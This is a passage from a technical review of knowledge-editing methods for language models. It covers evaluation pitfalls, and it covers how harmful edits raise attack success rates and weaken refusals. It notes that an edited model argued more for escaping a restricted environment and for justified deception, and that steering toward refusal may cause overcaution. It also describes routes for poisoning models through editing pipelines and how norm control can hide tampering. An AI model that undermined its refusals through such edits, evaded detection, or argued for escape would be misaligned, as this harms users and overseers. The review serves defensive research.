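The experiments of Chen and colleagues support much of this reply, since one of their three editors was fine-tuning in a single layer. On Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning inserted common misinformation with 88 percent efficacy, against 90 percent for ROME, and its edits carried over better to other names for the subject (86 percent against 72). It raised bias on unrelated topics about as much as ROME did. It was also no easier to notice, with BoolQ accuracy at 61.6 percent after it inserted a biased sentence, against 62.0 percent for ROME.

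ROME's advantage over fine-tuning is its reliability on some models. On the newer Mistral, it reached 73 percent efficacy with common misinformation, compared with 35 percent for fine-tuning. But the comparison used one simple form of fine-tuning, and a determined attacker would presumably try others. Editing seems to make some attacks easier and more reliable without making a new kind of harm possible.

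The reply does not weaken the point about model sharing. If fine-tuning is as dangerous as editing, there is more reason to verify where a model comes from, whichever method changed it.

It also assumes that the attacker has the weights. A company that keeps its model up to date might collect corrections from users, contractors or a public database and write them into the model in large batches. Someone who can add entries to that source could not fine-tune the model but could get a triple into the next batch. No experiment seems to have tested such a pipeline from end to end, but editing would add the most risk in this setting. To prevent such an attack, the company would have to check the facts before writing them into the model.

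## What the standard tests of editing miss

Before releasing an edited model, a company would probably check the edit's efficacy, generalization and specificity. A model can do well on all three and still write nonsense, answer real questions wrongly or respond differently to questions involving values.

### Scores that compare two probabilities

On CounterFact, the edit to Gazi University counts as successful if the model gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara". If those probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01 percent, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to meaningless fragments, the edit passes even though the model will almost never write "Glasgow".

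Probabilities this small occur in practice. In a check by Suresh and Hariharan, the unedited Phi-3 continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris" 0.014 percent of the time and "Berlin" 0.017 percent, although it wrote fluent and accurate text about other subjects. Whatever the cause, comparing the two numbers is a poor guide to what the model would write.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* shows how much such scores and generated text can differ. The table gives its results for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact beside the published ones. Consistency measures how similar the model's text about an edited subject is to reference text.

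| Llama 3 8B | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, reproduction | 7.8 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 568.7 | 3.6 |
| 2,000 edits, published | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622.5 | 32.4 |
| 2,000 edits, reproduction | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 | 569.5 | 3.4 |

The three probability scores closely match the published ones, but the consistency score is about a ninth of the published value. The unedited model scored just as low, which fits the suspected fault in the text-generation code. Suresh and Hariharan report that the edited models' text stayed incoherent after they replaced that code, but they give no figures for this test. The study therefore shows that good probability scores can't rule out incoherent writing, but it doesn't establish that AlphaEdit causes it.

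Fluency scores can also miss incoherent text, because they detect repetition but not strings of unrelated words. The incoherent text from the edited Llama model still scored 91 percent of the published value.

### Tests that supply part of the answer

Other editing tests check the words that a model predicts, but many use teacher forcing, which shows the model the correct answer up to that point before it predicts each token. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom the photographer Grete Stern married. If the model starts with "Carlos", the test marks that word wrong and replaces it with "Horacio" before the model continues. "Coppola" is then easy to predict, so the model gets half the credit even though it would not have given the correct answer on its own.

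Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this kind of test with ordinary question answering. They compiled QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question sets, and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For each model, they edited in the correct answers only to questions it had answered wrongly, starting each edit from a fresh copy of the model.

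HalluEditBench, which Huang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024), applies the same rule to more than 6,000 factual errors. They point out that older datasets don't check whether the model was wrong before the edit. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, for instance, the unedited Llama 3 8B already scored 37 percent for efficacy on ZsRE, though some of that probably comes from credit for single matching tokens. Huang, Chen and colleagues also found that success on the older datasets was a poor guide to success on real errors.

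The six editors that Yang and colleagues tested on Llama 2 7B Chat corrected an average of 38.5 percent of the QAEdit questions, while earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96 percent. The gap came mainly from the change of test rather than the new questions. Averaged over all three models, that change lowered scores from 95.6 to 43.8 percent on ZsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 percent on CounterFact.

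To find the cause, they changed the test conditions for 3,000 QAEdit questions on Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the scores are percentages. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, WISE stores edits in a separate memory, and ROME here refers to the corrected version of that method.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
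| Standard editing test | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| An instruction comes before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini marks each answer right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The answer runs until the model stops | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The standard test cuts the model off as soon as its answer is as long as the correct one. Letting the answer run to its natural end lowers ROME's score by 23 points, while removing teacher forcing, which Yang and colleagues single out in their abstract, lowers it by 8. When it wasn't cut off, an edited model answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The first two words match the target, but the rest makes the answer wrong.

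Some of these failures are less serious than the scores suggest. Another model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated his name several times. Someone who asked the question would still have learned the answer. Editing also may not be responsible for every failure of this kind, because Llama 3 8B is a base model, and base models often keep writing after they have answered.

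Results also varied widely between editors around the 38.5 percent average. ROME corrected 61 percent of the QAEdit questions on average across the three models, and GRACE corrected less than 2 percent. GRACE probably scored so low because an instruction before the question moves the input's internal vector outside the radius in which GRACE applies an edit.

For safety, cutting answers off at the target's length is the more worrying flaw, because harmful content often comes later in an answer. For example, such a test would have recorded only the opening refusal in the edited Llama's answer about fake identities.

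Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. The average success rate in realistic tests was 9.3 percent, or about 3 percent without FT-M, and neither ROME nor MEMIT exceeded 0.2 percent on any model. The standard test also gave ROME and MEMIT low scores, so it does detect some failures. It was much more misleading for FT-M on Llama 3 8B, which scored 92.5 percent on the standard test and 22.9 percent on the realistic one. The edited model also answered only 0.4 percent of unrelated questions as it should have.

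AlphaEdit was not among the six editors. Its efficacy of about 99 percent after 2,000 edits comes from comparing probabilities, so its success rate could be considerably lower when the model answers freely.

### Broken models that look safe

A safety test can also overstate how safe a damaged model is. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, answers 10 unsafely and refuses 90. After editing, it answers 10 unsafely, refuses 40 and responds to the other 50 with gibberish. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 10 percent both times, but the unsafe share of its coherent responses has doubled from 10 to 20 percent.

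Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with AlphaEdit on Qwen3 4B. The table shows two runs of 1,000 edits with different shares of harmful edits.

| Measure | 20% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 53.6% | 31.0% |
| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Efficacy | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| Generalization | 94.1% | 93.0% |
| Specificity | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5's average harm score | 3.41 | 3.36 |

The model with more harmful edits looks much safer if judged by attack success rate (ASR) alone. Its editing scores, efficacy and specificity, are also slightly higher. Only its MMLU score shows that it has become less capable.

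Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ASR to vague answers, but this explanation seems incomplete given the harm scores. If vague answers had replaced harmful ones, the average harm score should have fallen along with ASR, but it hardly moved. In other runs that left Qwen with an ASR of 29 to 33 percent, the average harm score was 2.6 to 3.1, below AlphaEdit's 3.36. The classifier may therefore have missed harmful content in badly written answers. Reading a sample of the answers it labeled safe would show which explanation is right.

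ASR did not fall in every run. When the harmless edits came from ZsRE instead of CounterFact, the same change in the share of harmful edits raised AlphaEdit's ASR from 36.4 to 41.9 percent. MMLU scores were higher in that experiment, at 0.49 and 0.57, so safety appeared to improve in the run where the model had lost the most ability.

A drop in ASR, like the improved safety scores that Li and colleagues reported after 100 edits, is therefore a good sign only if the model can still do ordinary tasks and answer harmless requests. An ability test should reveal a broken model, and XSTest should reveal one that refuses everything. Neither can replace ASR, because a model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests without losing much ability.

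### Changes that fixed questions miss

Even a broad set of tests covers only the behavior its designers thought to measure. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in behavior without deciding in advance which ones to test for.

They used ROME to write ten facts from ZsRE into the base version of Llama 3 8B, one after another. One edit changed the model to say that Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. Another changed it to say that Mohammad Naseem was living in Tajikistan when he died. The edits worked well by the usual standards, and accuracy on the edit prompts rose from 35.8 to 98.3 percent.

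A conventional personality test also showed almost no change. The test measures agreement with statements in 135 categories, such as extraversion or a desire for power, by comparing the model's probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No". On average, the edited model's agreement differed from the original's by about 1.5 percentage points.

Pope and colleagues then had both models respond freely to the same statements, to TruthfulQA questions and to the openings of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions and beliefs. They compared the responses in three steps:

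1. They sorted the prompts into groups by topic. For each group, GPT-5 read 20 responses from each model and described how the two models differed.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-Next 80B, read each description and scored 200 new responses by how well they fitted the original model rather than the edited one. It did not know which model had written them.
3. They kept a description only if the scores separated the two models better than chance, with a correction for testing many descriptions at once.

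They measured the separation by AUC, the probability that a random response from the original model scores higher than a random one from the edited model. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

On average, 41 of 135 descriptions passed for the personality statements, 37 of 50 for the Wikipedia openings and 13 of 15 for TruthfulQA. The clearest change was in subject matter. The edited model wrote repeatedly about Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as exiles, political prisoners or victims of assassination. For one group of openings, the AUC was 0.877. The subject matter is clearly related to the edits about Tirana and Tajikistan, though neither Belarus nor the Soviet Union was the new answer in any edit.

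The edited model also turned open questions into questionnaires, perhaps because ZsRE edits are short questions with fixed answers. According to GPT-5's summary of the descriptions that passed, the edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception and more often favored dominance.

The table compares the two kinds of test in five categories.

| Statements about | Change in agreement (points) | AUC for free responses | How the edited model's responses differed |
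|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.5 | 0.729 | Diagnoses and named scales in place of personal stories |
| Extraversion | +0.5 | 0.668 | Personality labels and survey items |
| Maximizing its impact on the world | −0.6 | 0.595 | More support for spending every resource on ambitious goals |
| Escaping a restricted test environment | −1.1 | 0.584 | Described the restrictions as imprisonment and argued more often for escape |
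| Acting dishonestly or harmfully for a good end | −1.7 | 0.583 | Treated deception and broken promises more readily as useful tools |

The evidence for a change in values is much weaker than the evidence for a change of subject. An AUC of 0.584 means the judge ranked a pair of responses correctly 58 percent of the time. When Pope and colleagues applied the description about escape to other groups of prompts, its AUC fell to 0.492, no better than guessing.

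Each description also combines several differences, so passing the test shows only that the whole description helps to tell the models apart. A judge could succeed because the description mentions a clinical tone or religious references, even if its claim about deception were wrong. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test GPT-5's summary statistically.

The number of descriptions that pass also depends on the judge. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, 29 passed with Qwen3-Next as the judge, 17 with GPT-5 nano, and 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The weakest findings are presumably the first to disappear when the judge changes.

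Some evidence supports the method, however. When Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, the procedure identified the persona in every run, even from prompts on other subjects. It also doesn't find differences in every comparison. When they compared Llama 2 7B with a version trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions for the personality statements passed. The procedure costs only about ten cents per description.

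All the results come from one model edited with one set of ten facts, so the change in values could be an effect of ROME, of those facts or of general damage. The edited model also contradicted itself and repeated itself more often, which suggests some damage. Writing ten facts about, say, Portuguese football into another copy of the original model would help to separate these causes. If that copy talked about football but became just as willing to justify deception, the particular facts would not be the cause. The model also had no safety training, so the experiment does not show how editing would affect a chat model's refusals.

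### What a claim of value-neutrality needs

No single test covers all these failures. Four measurements, each on the model before and after editing, seem to be the smallest set that would support a claim that an edit is value-neutral:

1. *The edited fact in free text.* The model should answer the edited question and its rewordings in its own words, with no cut at the target's length. Otherwise an edit that changed nothing would count as value-neutral.
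2. *Harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.* Judges should read each whole response and label it as a refusal, an answer or unusable text, so that gibberish doesn't count as a refusal.
3. *General ability.* The model should write out its answers to exam or reading questions, because comparing the probabilities of fixed options can hide a loss of coherent text.
4. *A blind comparison of free responses.* The prompts should cover ordinary subjects as well as values. Researchers should also compare two sets of responses from the unedited model, to see how often the procedure finds a difference where none exists.

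Researchers also need to decide beforehand how large a change they would accept, because a test that finds no difference may simply have been too small. Suppose they give the original and edited models the same 700 harmful requests, and 28 responses change from safe to unsafe while another 28 change from unsafe to safe. The attack success rate (ASR) stays the same, but the standard error of the difference is √56/700, or about 1.1 percentage points, so the 95 percent margin of error is about 2.1 points. This result would support a claim that the edits raised ASR by less than 3 points, but not a claim that they raised it by less than 1 point.

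Researchers need to test several samples of facts before drawing conclusions about sequences of edits, since one sequence may be unusual. Because damaging edits may be rare, conclusions about single edits require tests on many separately edited models. If researchers test 300 randomly chosen edits and find no damage, the true share of damaging edits could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That would be more than 200 of CounterFact's 21,919 edits.

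## Methods that limit the side effects and what they fail to protect

Some safeguards limit how much an edit can change a model's weights, and others preserve the model's behavior on a chosen set of inputs. Other methods store new facts outside the weights, or find and undo an edit afterwards. Developers usually judge these methods by how well the edits work and whether the model keeps its general abilities, so a method can look safe before anyone has checked whether the edited model still refuses harmful requests.

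### Making each update smaller

RECT, which Gu and colleagues proposed in a later version of their study of general abilities, removes part of each update. It ranks the weight changes by their size relative to the original weights, keeps a fixed percentage from the top and cancels the rest.

PRUNE, from Ma and colleagues' *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, shrinks the largest singular values of the total change made to a weight matrix since editing began. This limits the rise in the edited matrix's condition number.

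Xu and colleagues intervene earlier, when the editor chooses the new value vector. Their method, Editing Anchor Compression, multiplies each component of that vector by the gradient of the editing loss, then retrains only the components with the largest products. With this addition, ROME and MEMIT preserved more than 70 percent of the models' general abilities on four tasks, so the loss could still approach 30 percent.

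The table combines results from two studies of Llama 3 8B. Liu and colleagues measured efficacy and specificity on CounterFact after 1,000 rounds of editing. Wang and colleagues measured ASR after 100 edits from Mal-KSet, their set of harmful edits. All figures are percentages.

| Editor | Efficacy | Specificity | ASR after 100 harmful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.7 | 90.0 | 12.3 |
| MEMIT | 94.3 | 70.1 | 34.3 |
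| RECT | 94.4 | 70.7 | 56.7 |
| PRUNE | 82.8 | 56.2 | 36.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.6 | 77.2 | 48.6 |

RECT's editing scores are almost the same as MEMIT's, while PRUNE's are clearly worse. PRUNE also scored below MEMIT on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Neither method protected refusals from harmful edits. RECT's attack success rate was 22 points higher than MEMIT's on Llama, but the two rates were close on Qwen3 4B, at 21.7 and 20.9 percent, so the gap depends on the model. A small update can evidently weaken refusals if it teaches the model to comply. Wang and colleagues did not test RECT or PRUNE after harmless edits, where smaller updates may help more.

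Liu and colleagues add a different constraint to AlphaEdit. While the editor searches for the new value vector, it also runs the edit prompt with random noise added, and a penalty keeps the model's predictions for these noisy inputs close to the original ones. On Llama 3 8B, this raised specificity from 77.2 to 80.0 percent and lowered generalization from 91.8 to 90.4 percent. But because every noisy input is a version of the edit prompt, the penalty would protect only inputs that the model represents similarly. For the Gazi University edit, it would probably not protect the model's response to a request for help with fraud.

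### Stopping the edited layers from growing

Gupta and colleagues argue that locate-and-edit methods overfit each new fact. The unedited Llama 3 8B gives the correct object an average probability of 49 percent for facts it learned in training. For edited facts, the average is 77 percent with MEMIT and 99 percent with EMMET, a version of ROME that edits facts in batches. The researchers therefore stop adjusting the value vector as soon as the new object becomes the most probable next word in every context used for the edit. With this change, the average for MEMIT falls to 41 percent, and each edit takes 3.3 seconds instead of 8.7.

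Early stopping doesn't fully prevent the norms of the edited matrices from growing. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, they had increased more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit. Layer 8 originally contributed about 1 percent of the combined length of the vectors that the model's modules add to the hidden state. After the MEMIT edits, it contributed almost 40 percent, and the edited layers together contributed 85 percent.

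To limit this growth, Gupta and colleagues add a third term to MEMIT's objective:

minimize λ_p‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖² + λ_n‖Ŵ − W‖².

The first two terms protect old outputs and write the new facts, as in MEMIT. The third penalizes any change to the matrix, whatever input it affects. The solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λ_pK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λ_nI)⁻¹,

which is MEMIT's update with λ_nI added inside the inverse.

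In a two-dimensional example, the edited key is k* = (1, 1), a common key is (1, 0), a rare key is (0, 1), and the weighted covariance of the old keys is diag(4, 1). If r is the change intended for the output of k*, MEMIT changes the outputs for the common and rare keys by 0.11r and 0.44r. Setting λ_n = 1 reduces the rare key's change to 0.29r but slightly raises the common key's to 0.12r. The penalty therefore mainly protects the rare direction, which could help to preserve refusals if harmful requests lie in directions that Wikipedia text seldom uses. It also weakens the edit, moving the output for k* only 41 percent of the way to its new value instead of 56 percent.

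Gupta and colleagues call the combination of early stopping and the norm penalty ENCORE. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, its efficacy was 88.8 percent, compared with 72.7 for AlphaEdit and 49.7 for MEMIT. The researchers report no noticeable loss of general abilities, which they measured with MMLU and five tests of inference, sentiment, paraphrase and grammar.

Those results don't show that the rest of the model's behavior stayed the same. Specificity was 60.1 percent, compared with about 90 percent for the unedited model. The fluency score was 524, compared with 635 for the unedited model in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The main experiments include no refusal test.

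*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* attributes degradation to a feedback loop in which growing norms lead to still larger value vectors. Its method rescales the new value vectors using a fixed reference length taken from the original model. The paper acknowledges that keeping this length fixed may be a poor choice if later edits are harder or of a different kind.

### Editors for 20,000 edits and more

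Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, claim to support two million edits. For each edit, their method records a hidden state h and the gradient g, which indicates how the layer's output should change to make the new answer more likely. It joins the two into one vector z and normalizes each component:

ẑ = (z − μ)/(σ + ε).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all edits so far, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a component has averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 5, for instance, a new value of 25 becomes 3. The method then splits ẑ back into a normalized hidden state h̃ and gradient g̃. The desired change for the edit is

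v = −η‖h̃‖²g̃,

where η sets the overall strength. With the hidden states of a batch as the rows of H and the desired changes as the rows of V, the weight change is

Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV.

In tests with 20,000 ZsRE edits, removing the normalization lowered average efficacy from 84.5 to 36.2 percent. Keeping the normalization but stopping the updates to μ and σ lowered it to 1.1 percent.

UltraEdit's formula includes no sample of protected inputs. The UltraEdit paper argues that normalization makes one unnecessary because it turns the covariance of the old keys into roughly the identity matrix. But scaling each component separately doesn't remove correlations between components, and the update uses the original hidden states in H rather than the normalized ones.

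A high specificity score also doesn't show that a model's other behavior stayed the same. On UltraEditBench, a dataset the researchers built from Wikidata, the unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct answers about 27 percent of unrelated questions correctly. After two million edits, it answers 78 percent correctly, so roughly half of those answers must have changed from wrong to right. The edits may have taught the model what form of answer the dataset expects, which may be welcome but is still a change in its other behavior.

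After 20,000 ZsRE edits, the models' general abilities were close to their original level on tests of exam knowledge, sentiment, paraphrase and inference. The researchers acknowledge that they did not run these tests at larger scales, such as after two million edits. They also did not test refusal in their main experiments.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that fine-tuning performs badly as an editor mainly because researchers apply it badly. In editing studies, researchers usually train the model on one fact until it has learned it and then move to the next, so later facts overwrite earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning passes through the whole set several times. With 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, switching to repeated passes was enough to raise the efficacy of one fine-tuning method from 75.3 to 99.7 percent and its generalization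 from 67.2 to 91.8 percent.

General abilities stayed poor until the researchers also updated the weights on several facts at a time. They then tried 160 combinations of layer and module in the same model. The model could learn the facts through edits to almost any location, but editing the second feed-forward matrix in later layers usually did the least damage to other abilities. They call the resulting editor LocFT-BF and report that general abilities did not decline after 100,000 edits, or when they edited a model with 72 billion weights.

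Instead of editing each fact once, LocFT-BF fine-tunes the model again on all the facts so far whenever a new one arrives, so a developer has to store the old edits. The researchers chose where to edit based on arithmetic, exam questions and translation, not refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals, so testing them directly is particularly important for this editor.

The usual definition of success can also miss gradual damage. *More Edits, More Stable* requires an edited model to respond to unrelated inputs much as it did before the latest step. Suppose each step changes a random 0.1 percent of the model's answers to unrelated inputs. Every step could pass, but after 1,000 steps about 63 percent of those answers would have changed at least once. Comparing the edited model with the original would reveal this drift.

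### How SAME steers edits toward refusal

SAME (Safety-Aware Model Editing), Wang and colleagues' own editor, modifies AlphaEdit as follows:

1. It runs harmful questions from BeaverTails through the model twice, once with an instruction to refuse harmful questions and once with an instruction that demands a response. It keeps only questions for which both instructions work.
2. At the last layer to be edited, it records the hidden state xᵢ from the complying run and yᵢ from the refusing run.
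3. It fits a linear map T(x) = Ax + b that predicts the refusing state from the complying one by minimizing Σ‖yᵢ − T(xᵢ)‖².
4. For any hidden state h, it defines the safety direction d as (T(h) − h)/‖T(h) − h‖. If h = (1, 2) and T(h) = (4, 6), the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and d = (0.6, 0.8).
5. When it looks for the change δ in the hidden state that will produce the new object o*, it maximizes log P(o* | s, r) + α⟨δ, d⟩. The second term rewards changes that point toward refusal.
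6. It computes the projection P from 20,000 Wikipedia samples together with harmful questions that the original model answered safely.
7. It updates the weights with AlphaEdit's formula, but in the last edited layer it adds a multiple of d to the gap R between the new values and the old outputs.

The update in that layer is

ΔW = (R + (β/2)d)KᵀP(KKᵀP + K_pK_pᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where K contains the keys of the new facts and K_p those of earlier edits. On Llama, β is 0.5, so each edit aims for its new value plus a quarter of a unit toward refusal.

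The extra computation is modest. On Qwen3 4B, preparing the map and the projection takes about 39 minutes and only has to be done once. After that, 100 edits take 421 seconds, compared with 419 for AlphaEdit.

The paper's printed solution for A and b swaps the two kinds of hidden state. It predicts the complying state from the refusing one, so an editor implemented as printed would steer the model toward compliance. The drop in unsafe answers suggests that the error is in the text, not the code.

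The map predicted the refusing states almost perfectly on 150 held-out pairs (R² = 0.9998). But these pairs all came from harmful questions, while the editor applies the map to prompts such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". For these prompts, the direction may reflect the difference between the two instructions as much as any general tendency to refuse.

### How well SAME protects refusals

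Over 2,500 harmless CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, SAME kept the attack success rate between 12.0 and 12.6 percent, close to the unedited model's 12.3. After 2,000 edits, its rate was 8.4 points below AlphaEdit's, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. SAME's advantage over MEMIT is less certain. MEMIT has no special protection and ended at 14.9 percent, but with about 700 requests, the 2.3-point difference could easily be noise.

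With SAME, the ASR of Qwen3 4B fell from 9.7 percent before editing to 5.8 percent after 3,500 harmless edits. The model may have become safer, or it may have become too cautious. Every edit includes a push toward refusal, and these pushes will add up if they affect other inputs in the same direction. Wang and colleagues did not count refusals of harmless requests, so a test such as XSTest would be needed to distinguish greater safety from excessive caution.

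SAME also doesn't prevent other side effects. On Llama, its specificity fell from 78.6 percent after 500 edits to 66.8 percent after 2,500, when MEMIT's was still 74.3 percent.

Harmful edits are a harder test. The table shows SAME's ASR, in percent, after 1,000 edits with different shares from Mal-KSet.

| Model | No harmful edits | 5% harmful | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 21.1 | 23.4 | 31.7 | 43.7 |
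| Qwen3 4B | 9.0 | 10.4 | 8.3 | 10.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.1 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 17.4 |

SAME did much better than AlphaEdit, whose ASR on Llama was 61.1 percent when half the edits were harmful. But even with SAME, 50 harmful edits among 1,000 raised Llama's rate by 9 points, about as much as 2,000 harmless AlphaEdit edits had. The Qwen models were better protected. (For the 14B model with half the edits harmful, the paper's text gives 19.0 percent instead of the table's 17.4.)

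The editor may also write the harmful edits as successfully as before. Its efficacy on Llama was 99.6 percent in the run where half the edits were harmful. If that figure covers all 1,000 edits, nearly every harmful edit succeeded, and SAME only limited how far the effects spread to other requests.

Its two steering terms seem to work best together. In the Llama runs with 20 percent harmful edits, using both lowered ASR from 42.0 to 31.7 percent. ASR was 43.7 percent with only the value term and 39.4 percent with only the weight term, neither clearly different from 42.0.

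Protection also reduced generalization in some settings. In the same experiment, generalization fell from 94.2 percent with neither term to 89.8 with both. Doubling α lowered it further, to 86.5 percent, but improved ASR only from 31.7 to 30.9. On Qwen3, after 1,000 harmless ZsRE edits, SAME's generalization was 87.8 percent, compared with 94.2 for AlphaEdit. The harmless CounterFact edits showed no such reduction.

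Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAME may not stop misinformation. The method relies on the difference between a model's hidden states when it complies with harmful questions and when it refuses them, and a false medical statement can look like any other fact. For example, an edit that adds the claim that vaccines contain microchips involves no request for forbidden help, so SAME might not block it.

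### Keeping new facts outside the weights

SERAC, GRACE and WISE limit side effects by checking whether a stored edit should apply to each input. SERAC uses a classifier to send questions that match an edit to a smaller model, and GRACE compares the input's internal vector with stored ones. WISE edits a copy of a feed-forward matrix and uses the copy only when its output for an input differs enough from the original's. If this check finds no match, the model responds as it did before editing.

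Routing limits the damage to refusals. If it wrongly matches a share f of harmful requests to stored edits, the attack success rate (ASR) can rise by at most f, even if all of those requests get unsafe answers. Weight editing has no such limit, because every request passes through the edited layers.

However, the share f of harmful requests that wrongly match a stored edit may grow as more edits are stored. If each edit wrongly matches one harmful request in 100,000, then 100 edits can affect at most 0.1 percent of harmful requests, but 10,000 edits could affect up to 10 percent. A wrong match may also be worse in some designs, such as SERAC, which would pass the request to a smaller model that might not have had the same safety training as the main one.

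Routing can also miss questions that it should match. According to *UniEdit* (2025), a benchmark for editing methods, GRACE and SERAC held up best over long sequences of edits. But GRACE retrieved so few relevant edits that its generalization was almost the same as the unedited model's. SERAC generalized much better because it uses a classifier trained on example edits, although this requires suitable training data.

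WISE had trouble learning large numbers of facts in the UltraEdit experiments. After 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, its efficacy was 40.9 percent, compared with 36.8 percent for the unedited model. Specificity barely changed, falling from 38.9 to 37.4 percent, but this is a modest result given how few of the facts WISE learned. On Mistral 7B, after 17,000 edits based on real Wikidata revisions, accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 41.6 to 11.6 percent. Keeping the original weights therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's answers stay the same. One possible cause is that the routing sent unrelated questions to the edited copy.

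Retrieval leaves the weights and the network's design unchanged. A system searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the user's question and adds it to the prompt, so updating a fact means replacing a document. If the search finds nothing, the prompt stays the same. If it finds the wrong document, the effect lasts only as long as that text stays in the prompt.

Retrieval has its own drawbacks. Gu, Huang and colleagues point out that retrieved text can conflict with what the model has learned, and the model may follow either. They also note that external memories, which typically hold one entry per edit, grow as edits accumulate.

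None of these systems can distinguish true entries from false ones, so an attacker who can add entries to the memory or the document collection can plant false information without changing any weights. But each entry remains readable, or at least separate, so developers can remove a false one much more easily. Liu and colleagues therefore describe these methods as reversible.

### Detecting and undoing weight edits

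Youssef and colleagues call for countermeasures against malicious editing because people can share edited models without anyone verifying them. The simplest countermeasure is to check the model file. Gu, Huang and colleagues recommend cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if even one weight changes, and digital signatures that show who published the model. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it, but not whether the developer's own edits were accurate or harmless. If the fingerprints don't match, users still can't tell from them what has changed.

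An investigator who has the original weights can learn more. After one ROME edit, subtracting the old matrix from the new one leaves

r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Every row of this difference is a multiple of (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, so multiplying a row by C gives the direction of k*, the key for the edited subject. The investigator could compare this direction with the keys of likely subjects and discover that the edit concerned Gazi University. The columns give the direction of r, which contains information about the new object. A batch of 1,000 edits leaves a sum of up to 1,000 such patterns, which would be much harder to separate.

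An investigator who doesn't have the original weights has to look for unusual features in the edited model. After thousands of MEMIT edits, one clue would be an unexpectedly large norm in a few neighboring layers. ENCORE largely removes this clue because it keeps the lengths of the layers' outputs close to their original distribution. This safeguard against accidental damage can therefore make deliberate tampering harder to notice.

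Restoring the original weights reverses every edit exactly, but it also removes the legitimate ones. Gu, Huang and colleagues suggest using fast editors to reverse malicious changes individually. This can restore an answer without restoring the model. Suppose that ROME changes the university's location from Ankara to Glasgow, and a second ROME edit changes it back. If both edits use the same key k*, the total change to the matrix is

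(v′ − v)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*),

where v is the layer's original output for the university and v′ is the value that the second edit chose. The change disappears only if v′ = v. But ROME looks for a value that makes "Ankara" likely, and many different vectors could do that. Some of the disturbance to other inputs may therefore remain, even though the model again places the university in Ankara.

A harmful edit may also weaken the model's refusals on other topics, and correcting the edited answer may not restore them. After a repair, the developer should test the model against the original, as after any other edit.

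### Comparing the options

The table compares the main options, including what researchers know about their effect on refusals.

| Option | What it constrains | Evidence on refusal | Main cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECT and PRUNE | Size or stretching of the weight change | ASR rose sharply on Llama after 100 harmful edits; no ASR after harmless ones | Lower efficacy with PRUNE | Refusals after harmful edits |
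| ENCORE | Overfitting and growth of the edited layers | No test in the main experiments | Weaker individual edits | Neighboring facts; possibly refusals |
| UltraEdit | Scale of the signals behind each update | No test in the main experiments | Large changes in unrelated answers | Abilities beyond 20,000 edits; possibly refusals |
| LocFT-BF | Training order and edited location | Refusal played no part in choosing the location | Storing old edits and training on them again | Possibly refusals, as with other fine-tuning |
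| SAME | Direction of the update; protected inputs | Stable ASR over 2,500 harmless edits on Llama, but 43.7% with half of 1,000 edits harmful | Lower generalization in some tests | Misinformation; possible refusal of harmless requests |
| SERAC, GRACE and WISE | Inputs that can reach the stored edits | Absent from Wang and colleagues' comparison | Growing memory and missed rewordings | Wrong matches and false entries |
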